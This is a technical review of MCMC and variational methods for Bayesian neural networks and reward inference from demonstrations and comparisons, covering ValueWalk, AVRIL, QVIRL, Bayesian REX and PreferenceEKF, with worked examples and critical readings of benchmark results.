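The chain can explore the neighbourhood of its start well, and Schlager, Sommer and colleagues try to speed this up with information left over from training (*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, 2026). AdamW, a standard training algorithm, keeps a running average ν of each parameter's squared gradient, which indicates how steep the landscape is in that direction. They use √ν as the parameter's mass in stochastic-gradient HMC (HMC with minibatch gradients and friction), so that the sampler takes shorter steps where the landscape is steep. They also tried masses based on the last gradient alone and on an average of recent gradients.

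Across five tasks, ensembles with these masses improved on a deep ensemble's uncertainty scores by 9% to 10% on average. Sampling with the same mass for every parameter improved them by 7%, so most of the benefit came from sampling itself. When the sampler learned its masses during a warm-up period, the improvement was only 4%. Schlager and colleagues found that this adaptation made the masses in different chains very similar, and suggest that the lost variety explains the worse result. That is plausible, but chains with similar masses can still sit at different peaks. They measured prediction error and predicted probabilities, not how many peaks the ensemble covers.

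### How much should each peak count?

A Bayesian deep ensemble has the same weighting problem as an ordinary one, because every chain contributes the same number of samples. Suppose one peak holds 90% of the probability and predicts with 0.88 that a woman prefers the terse summary to the detailed one. The other holds 10% and predicts 0.12. The right average is

0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.80

If half the chains start at each peak, the ensemble predicts 0.50. Running the chains longer doesn't change this, because each chain stays at its own peak, and adding more chains only makes the estimate of 0.50 more precise. The ensemble would give the right answer if training from random starts reached each peak in proportion to its posterior probability, but there is no general reason to expect that.

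A peak's probability is roughly its height times its volume, so comparing heights alone doesn't give each peak's share of the probability. In a network with 1,000 parameters, a peak that is 1% wider than another in every direction has about 21,000 times the volume, and so has more probability even if the other peak is thousands of times taller. For the same reason, a small error in the estimated widths can make the comparison badly wrong.

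Egéa and colleagues estimate the volumes with the Laplace approximation. Their Gaussian at peak k gets the weight

c_k ∝ p(D | θ_k) p(θ_k) / √det(H_k)

where θ_k is the location of the peak and H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of U there. They then use the whole mixture q as a Metropolis-Hastings proposal that ignores the chain's current position. The algorithm accepts a candidate θ′ with probability

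min(1, w(θ′)/w(θ)), where w(θ) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)

Each candidate can come from any of the Gaussians, so the chain can jump between peaks without crossing a valley. The test also corrects the weights. If q proposed the two peaks in the example equally often, w would be about nine times as large at the heavier one. The chain would accept every move to that peak and only one in nine moves away from it, so it would spend 90% of its time there.

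This works well for a handful of parameters. Egéa and colleagues tested it on a neural network with two tanh units and at most seven free parameters. As the noise in the data shrank, the chain's acceptance rate approached 100% and its effective sample size approached the number of iterations. With more parameters, small mismatches between q and the posterior add up. If the Gaussians are 10% too wide in every direction and there are 100 parameters, the algorithm accepts about 34% of candidates. It accepts 0.3% with 1,000 parameters and essentially none with 10,000. The error bound of Egéa and colleagues also stays fixed only if the number of observations grows as the cube of the number of parameters.

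With all seven parameters free, the posterior had eight peaks. A two-unit tanh network has eight mirror images, so the peaks probably all represented the same function, and weighting them was easy. The experiment tests coverage only of peaks the researchers had already located. They point out that in practice someone has to find the peaks by optimisation, and that the effect of missing one deserves further study.

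*Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* tries to find the peaks and weight them at the same time. In each round, Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo*, draw many parameter settings from a proposal q and move a copy of each with a few MCMC steps. Both the originals and the moved copies get weights proportional to

[p(D | θ) p(θ) / q(θ)]^ε, with ε between 0 and 1

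Then they resample according to these weights, taking a share λ from the originals and the rest from the moved copies, and fit a new q to the result. If a moved copy reaches a plausible region where q is tiny, it gets an enormous weight, so the next q will cover that region.

An idealised version shrinks a measure of the distance between q and the posterior by a factor of 1 − ε each round. The practical version lacks this guarantee because it must fit q using a limited family of distributions. Cherradi and colleagues warn that this fitting step can merge separate peaks even after the samples have reached them.

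They tested coverage on artificial mixtures with known peaks. One ten-dimensional mixture had 4^5 = 1,024 peaks, and the initial q lay far from all of them. Using only the originals (λ = 1) left a final distance of about 20 between q and the mixture. Giving 20% of the weight to copies moved by Langevin steps reduced that distance to 0.8. On two other shapes, the no-U-turn sampler (NUTS) typically settled on a single peak, while the new method recovered the whole shape.

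They measured only predictions for a neural network with 550 parameters, which had one layer of 25 ReLU units and was trained on artificial data. The new method's average test loss over ten runs was 0.129, compared with 0.202 for a competing method designed for multimodal distributions and 0.222 for Langevin sampling with an accept-or-reject test. The standard deviation across the ten runs was 0.071, about the same as the gap between the new method and the next-best one, so a single run could easily do worse than the average suggests. Their q was a mixture of 20 Gaussians, but 25 units can be reordered in about 10^25 ways, so q can't have covered more than a tiny fraction of the peaks in weight space. The experiment doesn't show how many different functions q covered. They leave deep networks for future work.

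Stacking is a simpler reply to the weighting problem. One sets aside some answers, computes each chain's predictions for them, and chooses weights w_k, all non-negative and adding up to one, that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k P_k(y_i)

where P_k(y_i) is the probability that chain k gave to held-out answer y_i. This involves no volumes or determinants, so it works for networks of any size. Sommer and Rügamer mention weighting the samples as a promising and straightforward extension of current methods.

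But the stacking weights don't estimate the peaks' posterior probabilities. If the only held-out answer in the example is that the woman preferred the detailed summary, stacking gives the lighter peak all the weight and predicts 0.12 for the next such question. Bayes' rule would lower the heavier peak's probability from 90% to 55% and predict 0.54. Stacking becomes less erratic with more held-out answers, but someone with only 68 answers can't hold out many.

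Stacking also needs held-out answers on which the peaks disagree. If both peaks predict every answer equally well, all choices of weights get the same score, which gives no basis for favoring either peak on unfamiliar outcomes. Nor can stacking add a peak that no chain has found. It is probably most useful when the likelihood is misspecified, because the posterior's own weights may then predict badly, and choosing weights by their predictions is a sensible alternative.

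### What the benchmarks measure

Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, but they argue for sampling based on its computing time and predictive performance. They report that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as training that starting point did, whereas with older methods and software it took 10 or 100 times as long. A Bayesian deep ensemble should therefore take roughly twice as long as an ordinary deep ensemble with the same number of networks.

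One comparison used a small regression task, predicting the noise of an aircraft wing section with a network of three hidden layers of 16 units each. A single chain of 1,000 samples predicted as well as a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time on ten processor cores.

This is good evidence for sampling but fairly weak evidence for covering many peaks. The chain started at one trained network. If high barriers surrounded its peak, the chain couldn't have reached the places where the other 35 networks ended up, so exploring one neighbourhood thoroughly worked as well as finding 35 separate solutions. If there were no high barriers, covering several peaks wasn't much of a problem. Sommer and Rügamer attribute the advantage of such ensembles to local exploration, not size.

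They also collect results for four larger networks. In the table, "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the method gave to the correct class.

| Network | Parameters sampled | Measure | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | 11.2 million | Typical probability | 74% | 77% |
| Vision transformer, images | 22 million | Typical probability | 37% | 46% |
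| Wide convolutional network, images | 73 million | Typical probability | 57% | 73% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, fine-tuned | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English (lower is better) | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The baseline is a deep ensemble in the first two rows, stochastic weight averaging (which averages the weights from the later part of training) in the third, and stochastic gradient descent for Llama 3. The detection score is the chance that the model is more uncertain about a random unfamiliar text than about a random familiar one. For a reward model, the detection result may be the most useful in the table, because a system that detects unfamiliar answers can treat their scores with caution. But it came with a higher loss on English, so the claim that sampling consistently matches or beats strong baselines is slightly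 overstated.

The first two rows come from Sommer, Diao and colleagues, whose results are closer than the table suggests. Their microcanonical sampler reached 77.3% accuracy on the vision transformer, compared with 76.9% for the deep ensemble. On ResNet-18, cyclical SGLD did marginally better than their sampler, with a log predictive density of −0.258 against −0.260. That difference is well within the variation between runs, but Sommer and Rügamer leave cyclical SGLD out of their summary. The cyclical SGLD result supports sampling as strongly as the microcanonical one does, and it weakens the case for any particular sampler.

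These benchmarks all score predictions, mostly on data like the training data, not how many peaks a method covers. A method that covered every peak but weighted them badly could score worse than one that explored a single good peak.

Prediction can also take more computation than sampling saves. Each posterior sample is a complete set of weights, so scoring one answer requires running the network once per sample. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that prediction with current sampled networks can take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processor cores share the work. Training a chatbot with human feedback involves scoring a very large number of answers, so a 1,000-fold slowdown would be prohibitive. Storing 1,000 samples of a reward model with 70 billion parameters would also take 140 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

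For large models, they suggest sampling only a small set of added or selected weights, which leaves the rest of the network fixed at a single setting. For smaller models, they recommend storing all samples and then distilling them into a few representative ones. They hope that distillation could also correct an imbalance between peaks, but this would still require knowing how much probability each peak should have.

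## What has MCMC shown when rewards are inferred from demonstrations?

Researchers have been sampling posteriors over rewards inferred from demonstrations since 2007, mostly in worlds small enough to give every state its own reward. MCMC works well in those worlds, and a fairly demanding simulation test supports this. When a neural network represents the reward instead, the samples make good predictions, but there is very little evidence that they represent the posterior.

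### A planning problem at every step

To evaluate the Boltzmann likelihood of a proposed reward function, the learner has to plan with that reward function to find the action values Q\*(s, a). A standard method starts from a guess and updates every value from the others until they stop changing. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, the discount factor, so at γ = 0.9 it can take 44 sweeps to cut the error to 1%. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that planning once can take hours when it requires training a deep network, and that a sampler has to plan thousands of times.

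PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir introduced, saves computation by reusing the previous policy (the rule that assigns an action to every state). It gives each state its own reward and restricts the rewards to a grid of evenly spaced values. At each step it picks a neighbouring grid point at random and checks whether the current policy is still optimal there. The check takes little computation because, under a fixed policy, the action values are a linear function of the rewards. If another action is now better in some state, PolicyWalk improves the old policy until it is optimal again, which usually takes only a few rounds. Then it accepts or rejects the new rewards with the Metropolis-Hastings rule.

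Ramachandran and Amir tested MCMC on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. The average of the samples was closer to the true rewards than the single reward function returned by an earlier method. On a 16-state problem, they also compared the samples with the true rewards that had led the simulated expert to the same trajectory, and the two sets looked similar when plotted.

They proved, too, that PolicyWalk converges in a number of steps that grows only like N², where N is the number of states. This seems to contradict everything about samplers getting stuck, but the theorem assumes a uniform prior on rewards between −R_max and R_max, with R_max shrinking like 1/N. The bound contains a factor e^(2b), where

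b = 2αN R_max / (1 − γ)

and b is also the most by which the log density can differ between any two reward functions. No barrier can be higher than b, so the theorem covers only posteriors without deep valleys. At α = 1, γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1/N, b is 20 and the factor is about 2 × 10^17. Setting R_max to 1/(20N) brings it down to 7, but with 100 states the action values then differ by at most 0.01, and the demonstrator picks the better of two actions at most 50.25% of the time.

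Ramachandran and Amir reply that one can scale the rewards back up afterwards without changing the optimal policy. That is true of the policy. The likelihood, however, depends on α times the reward, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed α amounts to assuming a demonstrator who acts almost at random. (Their proof also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it changes with the reward. ValueWalk, the later sampler described next, keeps it.)

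### Sampling action values instead of rewards

Bajgar and colleagues built ValueWalk on the observation that planning is hard in only one direction. Going from rewards to action values requires solving for the best behaviour. Going back takes a single pass through the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in each. ValueWalk therefore proposes action values, computes the rewards they imply, and evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood on the action values.

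For example, suppose a woman is either at home or at a café, and she can stay where she is or go to the other place. Let γ = 0.5, and suppose the sampler proposes the action values in the second column.

| Place and action | Proposed Q | Best Q at the next place | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, stay | 2 | 4 | 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0 |
| Home, go to café | 4 | 6 | 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1 |
| Café, stay | 6 | 6 | 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
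| Café, go home | 3 | 4 | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

The result is easy to check. Staying at the café forever earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which is 6.

The prior is a density over rewards, but the chain moves through action values, so ValueWalk has to correct for the change of variables. A small box of action values around this proposal maps to a set of rewards with half the volume. In general the density becomes

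p(Q) = p(R) det(I − γP̄)

where P̄ holds the probabilities of moving from each pair of state and action to the next one, assuming she picks the best action there. In the example the determinant is 0.5. Give each reward a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and suppose the learner has seen her go from home to the café once. The prior is 0.253 up to a constant, the likelihood at α = 1 is 0.88, and the product with the determinant is 0.111. ValueWalk passes this number and its gradient to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The exact maximum is not smooth, so in practice a softened version replaces it.

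In the two-place world, the determinant is 0.25 if staying is always best and 0.75 if going is always best, so omitting it would triple the relative weight of the first kind of reward function. The error could be much larger with nine states and γ = 0.9, where the determinant is 10^(−9) if every state leads back to itself under the best policy and 0.61 if the states form one long loop. Bajgar and colleagues nevertheless report that omitting the determinant makes no significant difference to the samples in practice. Perhaps the demonstrations leave so few plausible policies that their determinants are similar, but that could change if the expert demonstrated less.

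The Bellman equation also limits the posterior to at most one peak per policy. As long as the best policy stays the same, the rewards are a linear function of the action values and the determinant is constant. With a Gaussian prior, the log posterior is then concave throughout the region where that policy is best, by the same reasoning as for a linear reward. Softening the maximum slightly blurs the edges of these regions. The number of possible policies is enormous, but a few dozen demonstrated steps rule out most of the ones that matter.

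### What the gridworlds showed

Bajgar and colleagues used a 3×3 gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from square to square. A goal worth 10 sits in the top right corner, where the episode ends, and a hazard worth −30 is next to it. They gave the samplers 50 demonstrated steps, full knowledge of how moves work, and an independent Gaussian prior with standard deviation 10 on each square's reward. They repeated the timing on larger boards and added a version of PolicyWalk that uses HMC.

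| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with HMC | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246 s | 18.4 s | 0.77 s |

The entries are seconds per effective sample. At 144 states, HMC makes PolicyWalk 13 times as fast, and sampling action values makes it another 24 times as fast. A thousand effective samples would take PolicyWalk 68 hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

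On the smallest board, R-hat was at most 1.01 for all nine rewards, and the PolicyWalk and ValueWalk samples did not differ significantly on any of them in a statistical test. This agreement is reassuring because the samplers move differently: PolicyWalk takes small steps on a grid of rewards, while ValueWalk takes long steps through action values.

The posterior concentrated near the true rewards except at the goal, whose reward could be positive or mildly negative. If the other squares are unpleasant enough, an expert will exit through the goal even when its reward is negative. The posterior forms a single ridge connecting reward functions with a pleasant goal to those with unpleasant squares. Heading for the goal is still the best policy halfway between them, so nothing forces the density down there. Along the ridge, the goal's reward falls only if the others fall too. The hazard's posterior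 was strongly skewed, and some pairs of rewards were tightly correlated, with a sharp edge where the expert's choices rule out one being higher than the other. A set of independent Gaussians could not represent the skew, the correlations or the sharp edge.

### Why AVRIL's posterior was too narrow

Chan and van der Schaar had avoided the planning problem differently, with a variational method called Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). One network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state, and a second network outputs a single set of action values. For each observed transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), AVRIL maximises

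log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) )

where q is the Gaussian for the reward. The last term ties the two networks together by asking that the reward implied by the action values be likely under q.

On the 3×3 board, AVRIL's posteriors were so narrow that the true rewards of both the goal and the hazard were extremely unlikely. It would be natural to blame the Gaussian, but the action values are the more likely cause. There is only one set of them, so they imply a single number for each reward, and the last term pulls q towards that number. If the mean of q has already reached it, the best variance is

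σ² = (1 − λ) × prior variance

This doesn't depend on how many demonstrations the expert gave, because both terms appear once per transition. At λ = 1 the variance falls to zero. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the step to a single set of action values "theoretically suspect".

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw the same sensitivity in another 3×3 world. At λ = 0.5, the standard deviation was below 0.001 in eight of nine states, and at λ = 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior. (The collapse can come well before λ = 1 when several transitions share one state's reward, since each adds its own pull.)

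The same paper introduces QVIRL, which helps to separate the two suspected causes. Like AVRIL, QVIRL is a variational method that uses a Gaussian, but its Gaussian covers the action values and their correlations. The Bellman equation then converts this Gaussian into a distribution over rewards, with a second Gaussian approximating the maximum. The paper compares both methods with 5,000 ValueWalk samples on each of 100 random 8×8 boards, with five demonstrations of at most five steps. AVRIL was given the board's dynamics and a λ chosen on ten other boards to match ValueWalk as closely as possible.

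| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of predicted actions from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average return in the worst 10% of cases | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

When action values are treated as uncertain, a Gaussian covers the true rewards as often as it should. Most of AVRIL's overconfidence therefore came from using a point estimate of them, and the original comparison between ValueWalk and AVRIL provides little evidence about how much a Gaussian worsens the results.

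The last two rows suggest that QVIRL does lose some accuracy relative to ValueWalk. The fourth measures how far apart two methods' action probabilities are, and QVIRL is nearly as far from ValueWalk as AVRIL is. For the fifth, each method chose a cautious policy by maximising the average return over the worst 10% of its own posterior. These policies were then scored on ValueWalk's samples, which favours ValueWalk, using a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best one gets 100 under the true reward. Still, QVIRL's cautious policy scored only 0.7 more in the worst cases than its ordinary policy, which scored 49.0, and the average return over the posterior fell from 106 to 90. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. In their 3×3 world, the Gaussian fitted the state values well but was noticeably worse for the rewards,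 many of which had skewed distributions.

The first row is also the best test of MCMC in this literature. It closely matches the repeated check on simulated data, with true rewards drawn from the prior. ValueWalk's 88.8% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so it falls slightly short of 90%, possibly because the boards end the episode at the highest-reward squares, which the learner's prior ignores. A sampler that regularly missed half of the posterior would have done far worse. But the test covers tables of 64 rewards, where each policy allows at most one peak, and the posterior may have had few separate peaks to miss.

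### From a table to a network

Most tasks have too many states for a table. The second version of ValueWalk therefore samples the weights of a network that outputs action values. For each proposed set of weights, it computes the likelihood of the demonstrated actions as before. Then it picks a set of transitions, uses the Bellman equation to find the implied reward at each, and evaluates a Gaussian-process prior on those rewards. (A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that gives similar inputs similar outputs.)

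The method adds several approximations. In the experiments, it replaced the average over possible next states with the single next state in the demonstration, which is exact only if transitions are deterministic. The prior also constrained rewards only at demonstrated transitions, so the method learned little about states the expert avoided. AVRIL also makes both simplifications.

The network version also drops the determinant. A determinant requires a square matrix, and a network usually has a different number of weights from the number of rewards being checked. The proof that the chain satisfies detailed balance for the reward posterior covers only the tabular version, and Bajgar and colleagues call the network version's result an approximate posterior.

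The published algorithm has no separate prior on the weights either. If a hidden unit's bias is very negative, the unit outputs practically the same number for every input. Lowering the bias further changes neither the likelihood nor the rewards, so the density never falls off in that direction and its integral is infinite. Unless the code adds a prior on the weights, the chain has no distribution to converge to, although a run of ordinary length may not move far enough to reveal the problem.

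### Control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tested the network version on three simulated tasks from the AVRIL paper: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a double pendulum, and landing a spacecraft. They gave the learner between 1 and 15 demonstrations, with five sets of each size. The learner then chose the action with the highest median value across its samples.

With 15 demonstrations, both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the expert, but ValueWalk needed fewer demonstrations to do so. With more data, ValueWalk predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations better and became more certain, as one would expect, while AVRIL tended to become less certain. In the landing task, with little data, AVRIL gave the expert's actions an average log probability of about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 1 in 20,000 when there are only four actions to choose from.

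Sampling took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL. The networks were small, with one hidden layer of 8 units for the pole, one of 16 for the pendulum, and two of 24 for the spacecraft. With one output per action, the largest has 916 weights and biases.

The results support Bajgar and colleagues' explanation that treating action values as uncertain helps when demonstrations are scarce. The results don't isolate the benefit of MCMC, because ValueWalk and AVRIL also differed in their priors and network sizes, though AVRIL usually did worse when given the smaller networks. QVIRL, which uses a Gaussian, later reached expert level in the landing task with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, in 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

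For the neural networks, Bajgar and colleagues report neither the number of chains nor an R-hat. They took 10,000 samples for the spacecraft task and 5,000 for each of the others. The warm-up for the spacecraft was 4,000 steps according to the main text but 2,000 according to the appendix. The argument that allows one peak per policy fails here because a network's action values aren't linear in its weights. A chain that explored only one peak could have produced the same scores.

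### Later work

Most later uses of these samplers have been on small problems. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk, both with HMC, to choose which situation the expert should demonstrate next. It restarted the sampler after each new demonstration, with 100 warm-up steps and 200 to 1,000 samples depending on the task. It also tried AVRIL and found its uncertainty estimates unreliable for this purpose. In a similar experiment by Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten queries, as it would if its variance hardly responded to data.

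*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses Gibbs sampling, a form of MCMC that redraws one group of unknowns at a time. For language models, *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds on AVRIL's variational approach.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) reconstructs a posterior with several peaks and checks the result against Metropolis-Hastings. But in that experiment the observer watches another learner's noisy optimisation, and the reward function it recovers is that learner's log posterior. The peaks are in the learner's objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sampler can cover several peaks in the observer's own posterior over rewards.

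Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues use ValueWalk as ground truth only on the gridworlds. For the landing task, they write that no scalable Bayesian reference is available, although ValueWalk had run on that task two years earlier. They may mean that a sampler that takes hours is too slow to restart after every query. Either way, they had no trusted posterior for a neural network to check QVIRL against.

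## What has been found when rewards are learned from comparisons?

Sampling reward functions from demonstrations is slow because evaluating each candidate's likelihood requires planning. With comparisons, the learner computes the likelihood by adding up the candidate's rewards along two recorded trajectories and applying the Bradley-Terry formula. This should make it easier to sample a whole network, but Brown et al. and Zhou and Biyik both use MCMC only on the last layer's weights, after training the reward network in the ordinary way and freezing the other layers.

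### One layer, one peak

In state s, the frozen layers pass a list of numbers φ(s) to the last layer, which has weights v. The reward of a state is v·φ(s), and the total reward of a trajectory is v·Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over its states. The difference in total reward between two trajectories is therefore linear in v, and with a Gaussian prior the posterior is log-concave and has a single peak. Good performance on this posterior doesn't show that a sampler can handle one with many peaks.

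The full network's posterior may still have many peaks, but training ends at one of them before sampling starts. Consider again the woman who likes her coffee hot or iced but not lukewarm, and the one-unit reward v tanh(wx + b). Suppose training ends at the rising reward, with w = 2 and b = −2. We freeze those two weights and infer only v from her 40 answers. With a standard normal prior, v has one peak at 1.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.47. The model then gives a probability between roughly 0.76 and 0.99 that she prefers hot coffee to iced. If training had ended at the falling reward, that probability would have been between 0.01 and 0.24. In either case, the chains would mix easily and R-hat would be close to 1.

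Last-layer inference also tends to use the answers twice, first to train the features and then to infer v as if the features had been fixed in advance. Features tuned to a few dozen answers make those answers look easy to explain, so the posterior tends to be too narrow.

### Bayesian REX

The best-developed version of this compromise is Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), which Brown and colleagues published in 2020 and applied to five Atari games. The training data were 12 recordings of mediocre play, with the score hidden, and labels marking the better recording in each of the 66 possible pairs.

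A network first learned to turn each stack of four video frames into 64 features. Because features trained only on the ranking might overfit, the network was also trained to infer the player's action between two frames, predict the next features, estimate the time between two frames, and reconstruct the image. Without the ranking task, the final agent scored 0 in Enduro and under 200 in Beam Rider, where the full set of tasks led to scores above 5,000. In Space Invaders, however, the ranking task alone did better than the full set.

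Freezing the features makes sampling fast because the feature sums Φ never change. If the 12 recordings had 1,000 frames each, the network would process the 12,000 frames once, and each proposal would then need only 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If proposals changed the whole network, each would require 12,000 new evaluations, for a total of 2.4 billion over 200,000 steps. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to train an agent for each proposed reward, so a single sample would have taken more than ten hours on a graphics card.

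Instead of using a Gaussian prior, they rescaled every proposed v to length 1 and rejected any v that gave the worst recording a negative total reward. The single-peak proof doesn't cover this case because it relies on straight lines between weight vectors, and those lines leave the sphere. For example, with two features, the feature differences between the chosen and rejected outcomes might be (2, 0.2) in one comparison and (−2, 0.2) in another. On the circle of weight vectors with length 1, the likelihood then has a peak of 0.30 at (0, 1) and another of 0.20 at (0, −1), with valleys of about 0.10 between them. The condition on the worst recording removes half of the circle, but part of a second peak can remain at the edge of the other half. It is unknown whether this happened in the Atari posteriors, but even for last-layer inference, whether the posterior has a single peak depends on the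 prior.

The 66 comparisons are also partly redundant, because they involve only 12 feature sums, whose differences span at most 11 directions. The condition on the worst recording adds one more. In at least 52 of the 64 directions, only the prior constrains the posterior.

Exploring those directions takes a while. For four of the games, each proposal added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. If the posterior were completely flat and the chain accepted every proposal, successive values of a weight would have a correlation of 0.9992. The 195,000 steps left after the burn-in would then be worth about 77 independent samples, and an estimate of the 5th percentile would rest on the lowest four. (The real figure depends on how many proposals the chain rejected and how tightly the comparisons constrained the weights, but it is probably a long way below 195,000.)

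The posterior was tested by training one agent on its mean reward function and another on its most probable one. The table compares the agents' game scores with those of T-REX, an earlier method that fits a single reward network to the same comparisons.

| Game | Best recording | Posterior mean | Most probable reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
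| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

The mean reward led to better play than in any of the recordings in all five games, and it beat T-REX in three. It did much better than the most probable reward in Enduro and was never far behind it in the other games. The open directions may explain this, because averaging over the samples cancels most of the arbitrary weight in those directions, whereas a single sample keeps it. However, each score is an average over 30 games, and reinforcement learning varies enough between runs that repeating the training could change some of these comparisons.

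One experiment tested whether the posterior could detect an agent that exploits the reward model. In Beam Rider and Seaquest, an agent that does nothing survives until the emulator stops after 99,994 steps, but scores zero. The table compares this agent with the longest-trained of four partly trained agents.

| Game and agent | Predicted total reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
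| Beam Rider, trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, idle | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Seaquest, trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest, idle | 2,472 | 843 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, the average predicted reward is higher for the idle agent than for the trained one, but the 5th percentile shows that the prediction is very uncertain, so a cautious system would choose the trained agent. In Seaquest, even the 5th percentile favours the idle agent by a factor of more than 30. Nearly all the sampled rewards wrongly favoured the idle agent. More sampling of the last layer probably wouldn't have helped, though a network with different features might have given different predictions. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of idle play, the idle agent's average predicted reward fell to −322 and its 5th percentile to −578.

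An ensemble of five T-REX networks gave accurate average predictions for Beam Rider, but its lower bounds ranked the best of the partly trained agents far below the worst. Each lower bound was the 5th percentile of the networks' predictions, which with only five networks is little more than the lowest prediction.

Comparisons are informative when the outcomes vary in quality. Rankings and demonstrations were compared directly in small gridworlds, where planning takes little time. With 20 ranked random walks, Bayesian REX produced a policy whose value fell 0.006 short of the best policy's, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning fell 0.009 short with 20 optimal demonstrations. When Bayesian REX also received only the 20 optimal demonstrations, and had to generate worse examples for comparison, it fell 0.034 short.

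### A Kalman filter against last-layer MCMC

Six years later, Zhou and Biyik used last-layer MCMC as a baseline for PreferenceEKF, their Kalman filter for neural reward models. The 12 tasks included simulated walking robots, a robot hand twirling a pen, and mazes. For each question, a simulated annotator compared two 50-step segments of behaviour, with Bradley-Terry noise making roughly 5% to 15% of the answers wrong. The learner began with eight answers, then asked 60 questions from a pool of 150,000. Zhou and Biyik ran each task with 12 random seeds.

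PreferenceEKF finds its 200 directions by training the network on the first eight answers and saving 200 snapshots of its weights during training. Since 200 snapshots span at most 200 directions, these directions cover the snapshots' full span, and the filter can only change the weights within it. The prior is a Gaussian with variance 0.07 in each direction. The reward is linear in the last layer's weights but not in these directions, because moving along them changes every layer. The exact posterior in this subspace could therefore have several peaks, but the filter assumes there is only one.

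The table summarises the likelihood results. The score is the rescaled area under the curve of test log likelihood against the number of answers received, so methods that learn quickly score higher. The middle column shows how much each method improved when it chose questions for their information gain instead of at random.

| Method | Gain from choosing questions | PreferenceEKF's lead |
|---|---|---|
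| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace, all weights | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |

Dropout switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction and uses the variation between predictions as a measure of uncertainty. PreferenceEKF and last-layer MCMC were practically tied, and both did well. But choosing questions using the posterior, rather than at random, barely improved PreferenceEKF's results, even though this was the reason for having a posterior. Either its uncertainty poorly indicated which questions were informative, or random questions were already good enough. Last-layer MCMC improved slightly more, and the ensemble improved the most, from a lower starting point.

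The ensemble's size also matters. In a separate test with three seeds, an ensemble of five networks gave the correct answers a typical probability of 60%, compared with 80% for five samples from PreferenceEKF. With 100 of each, the probabilities were 73% and 77%. The trend is noisy, since an ensemble of 150 did slightly worse than one of 100. Larger ensembles may reach more peaks, or they may just average out more of the noise in training.

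PreferenceEKF's clearest advantage was speed. It took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for last-layer MCMC, 355 for the Laplace approximation and roughly 60 for the ensemble. Zhou and Biyik describe it as more than 40 times as fast as MCMC, though these runtimes imply a factor of more than 60. They acknowledge that the test favoured PreferenceEKF, which updates on only the newest answer, while the other methods started again from all the answers every time. When they cut the other methods' computation to match, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace methods failed to learn. Last-layer MCMC still worked but was slower than PreferenceEKF.

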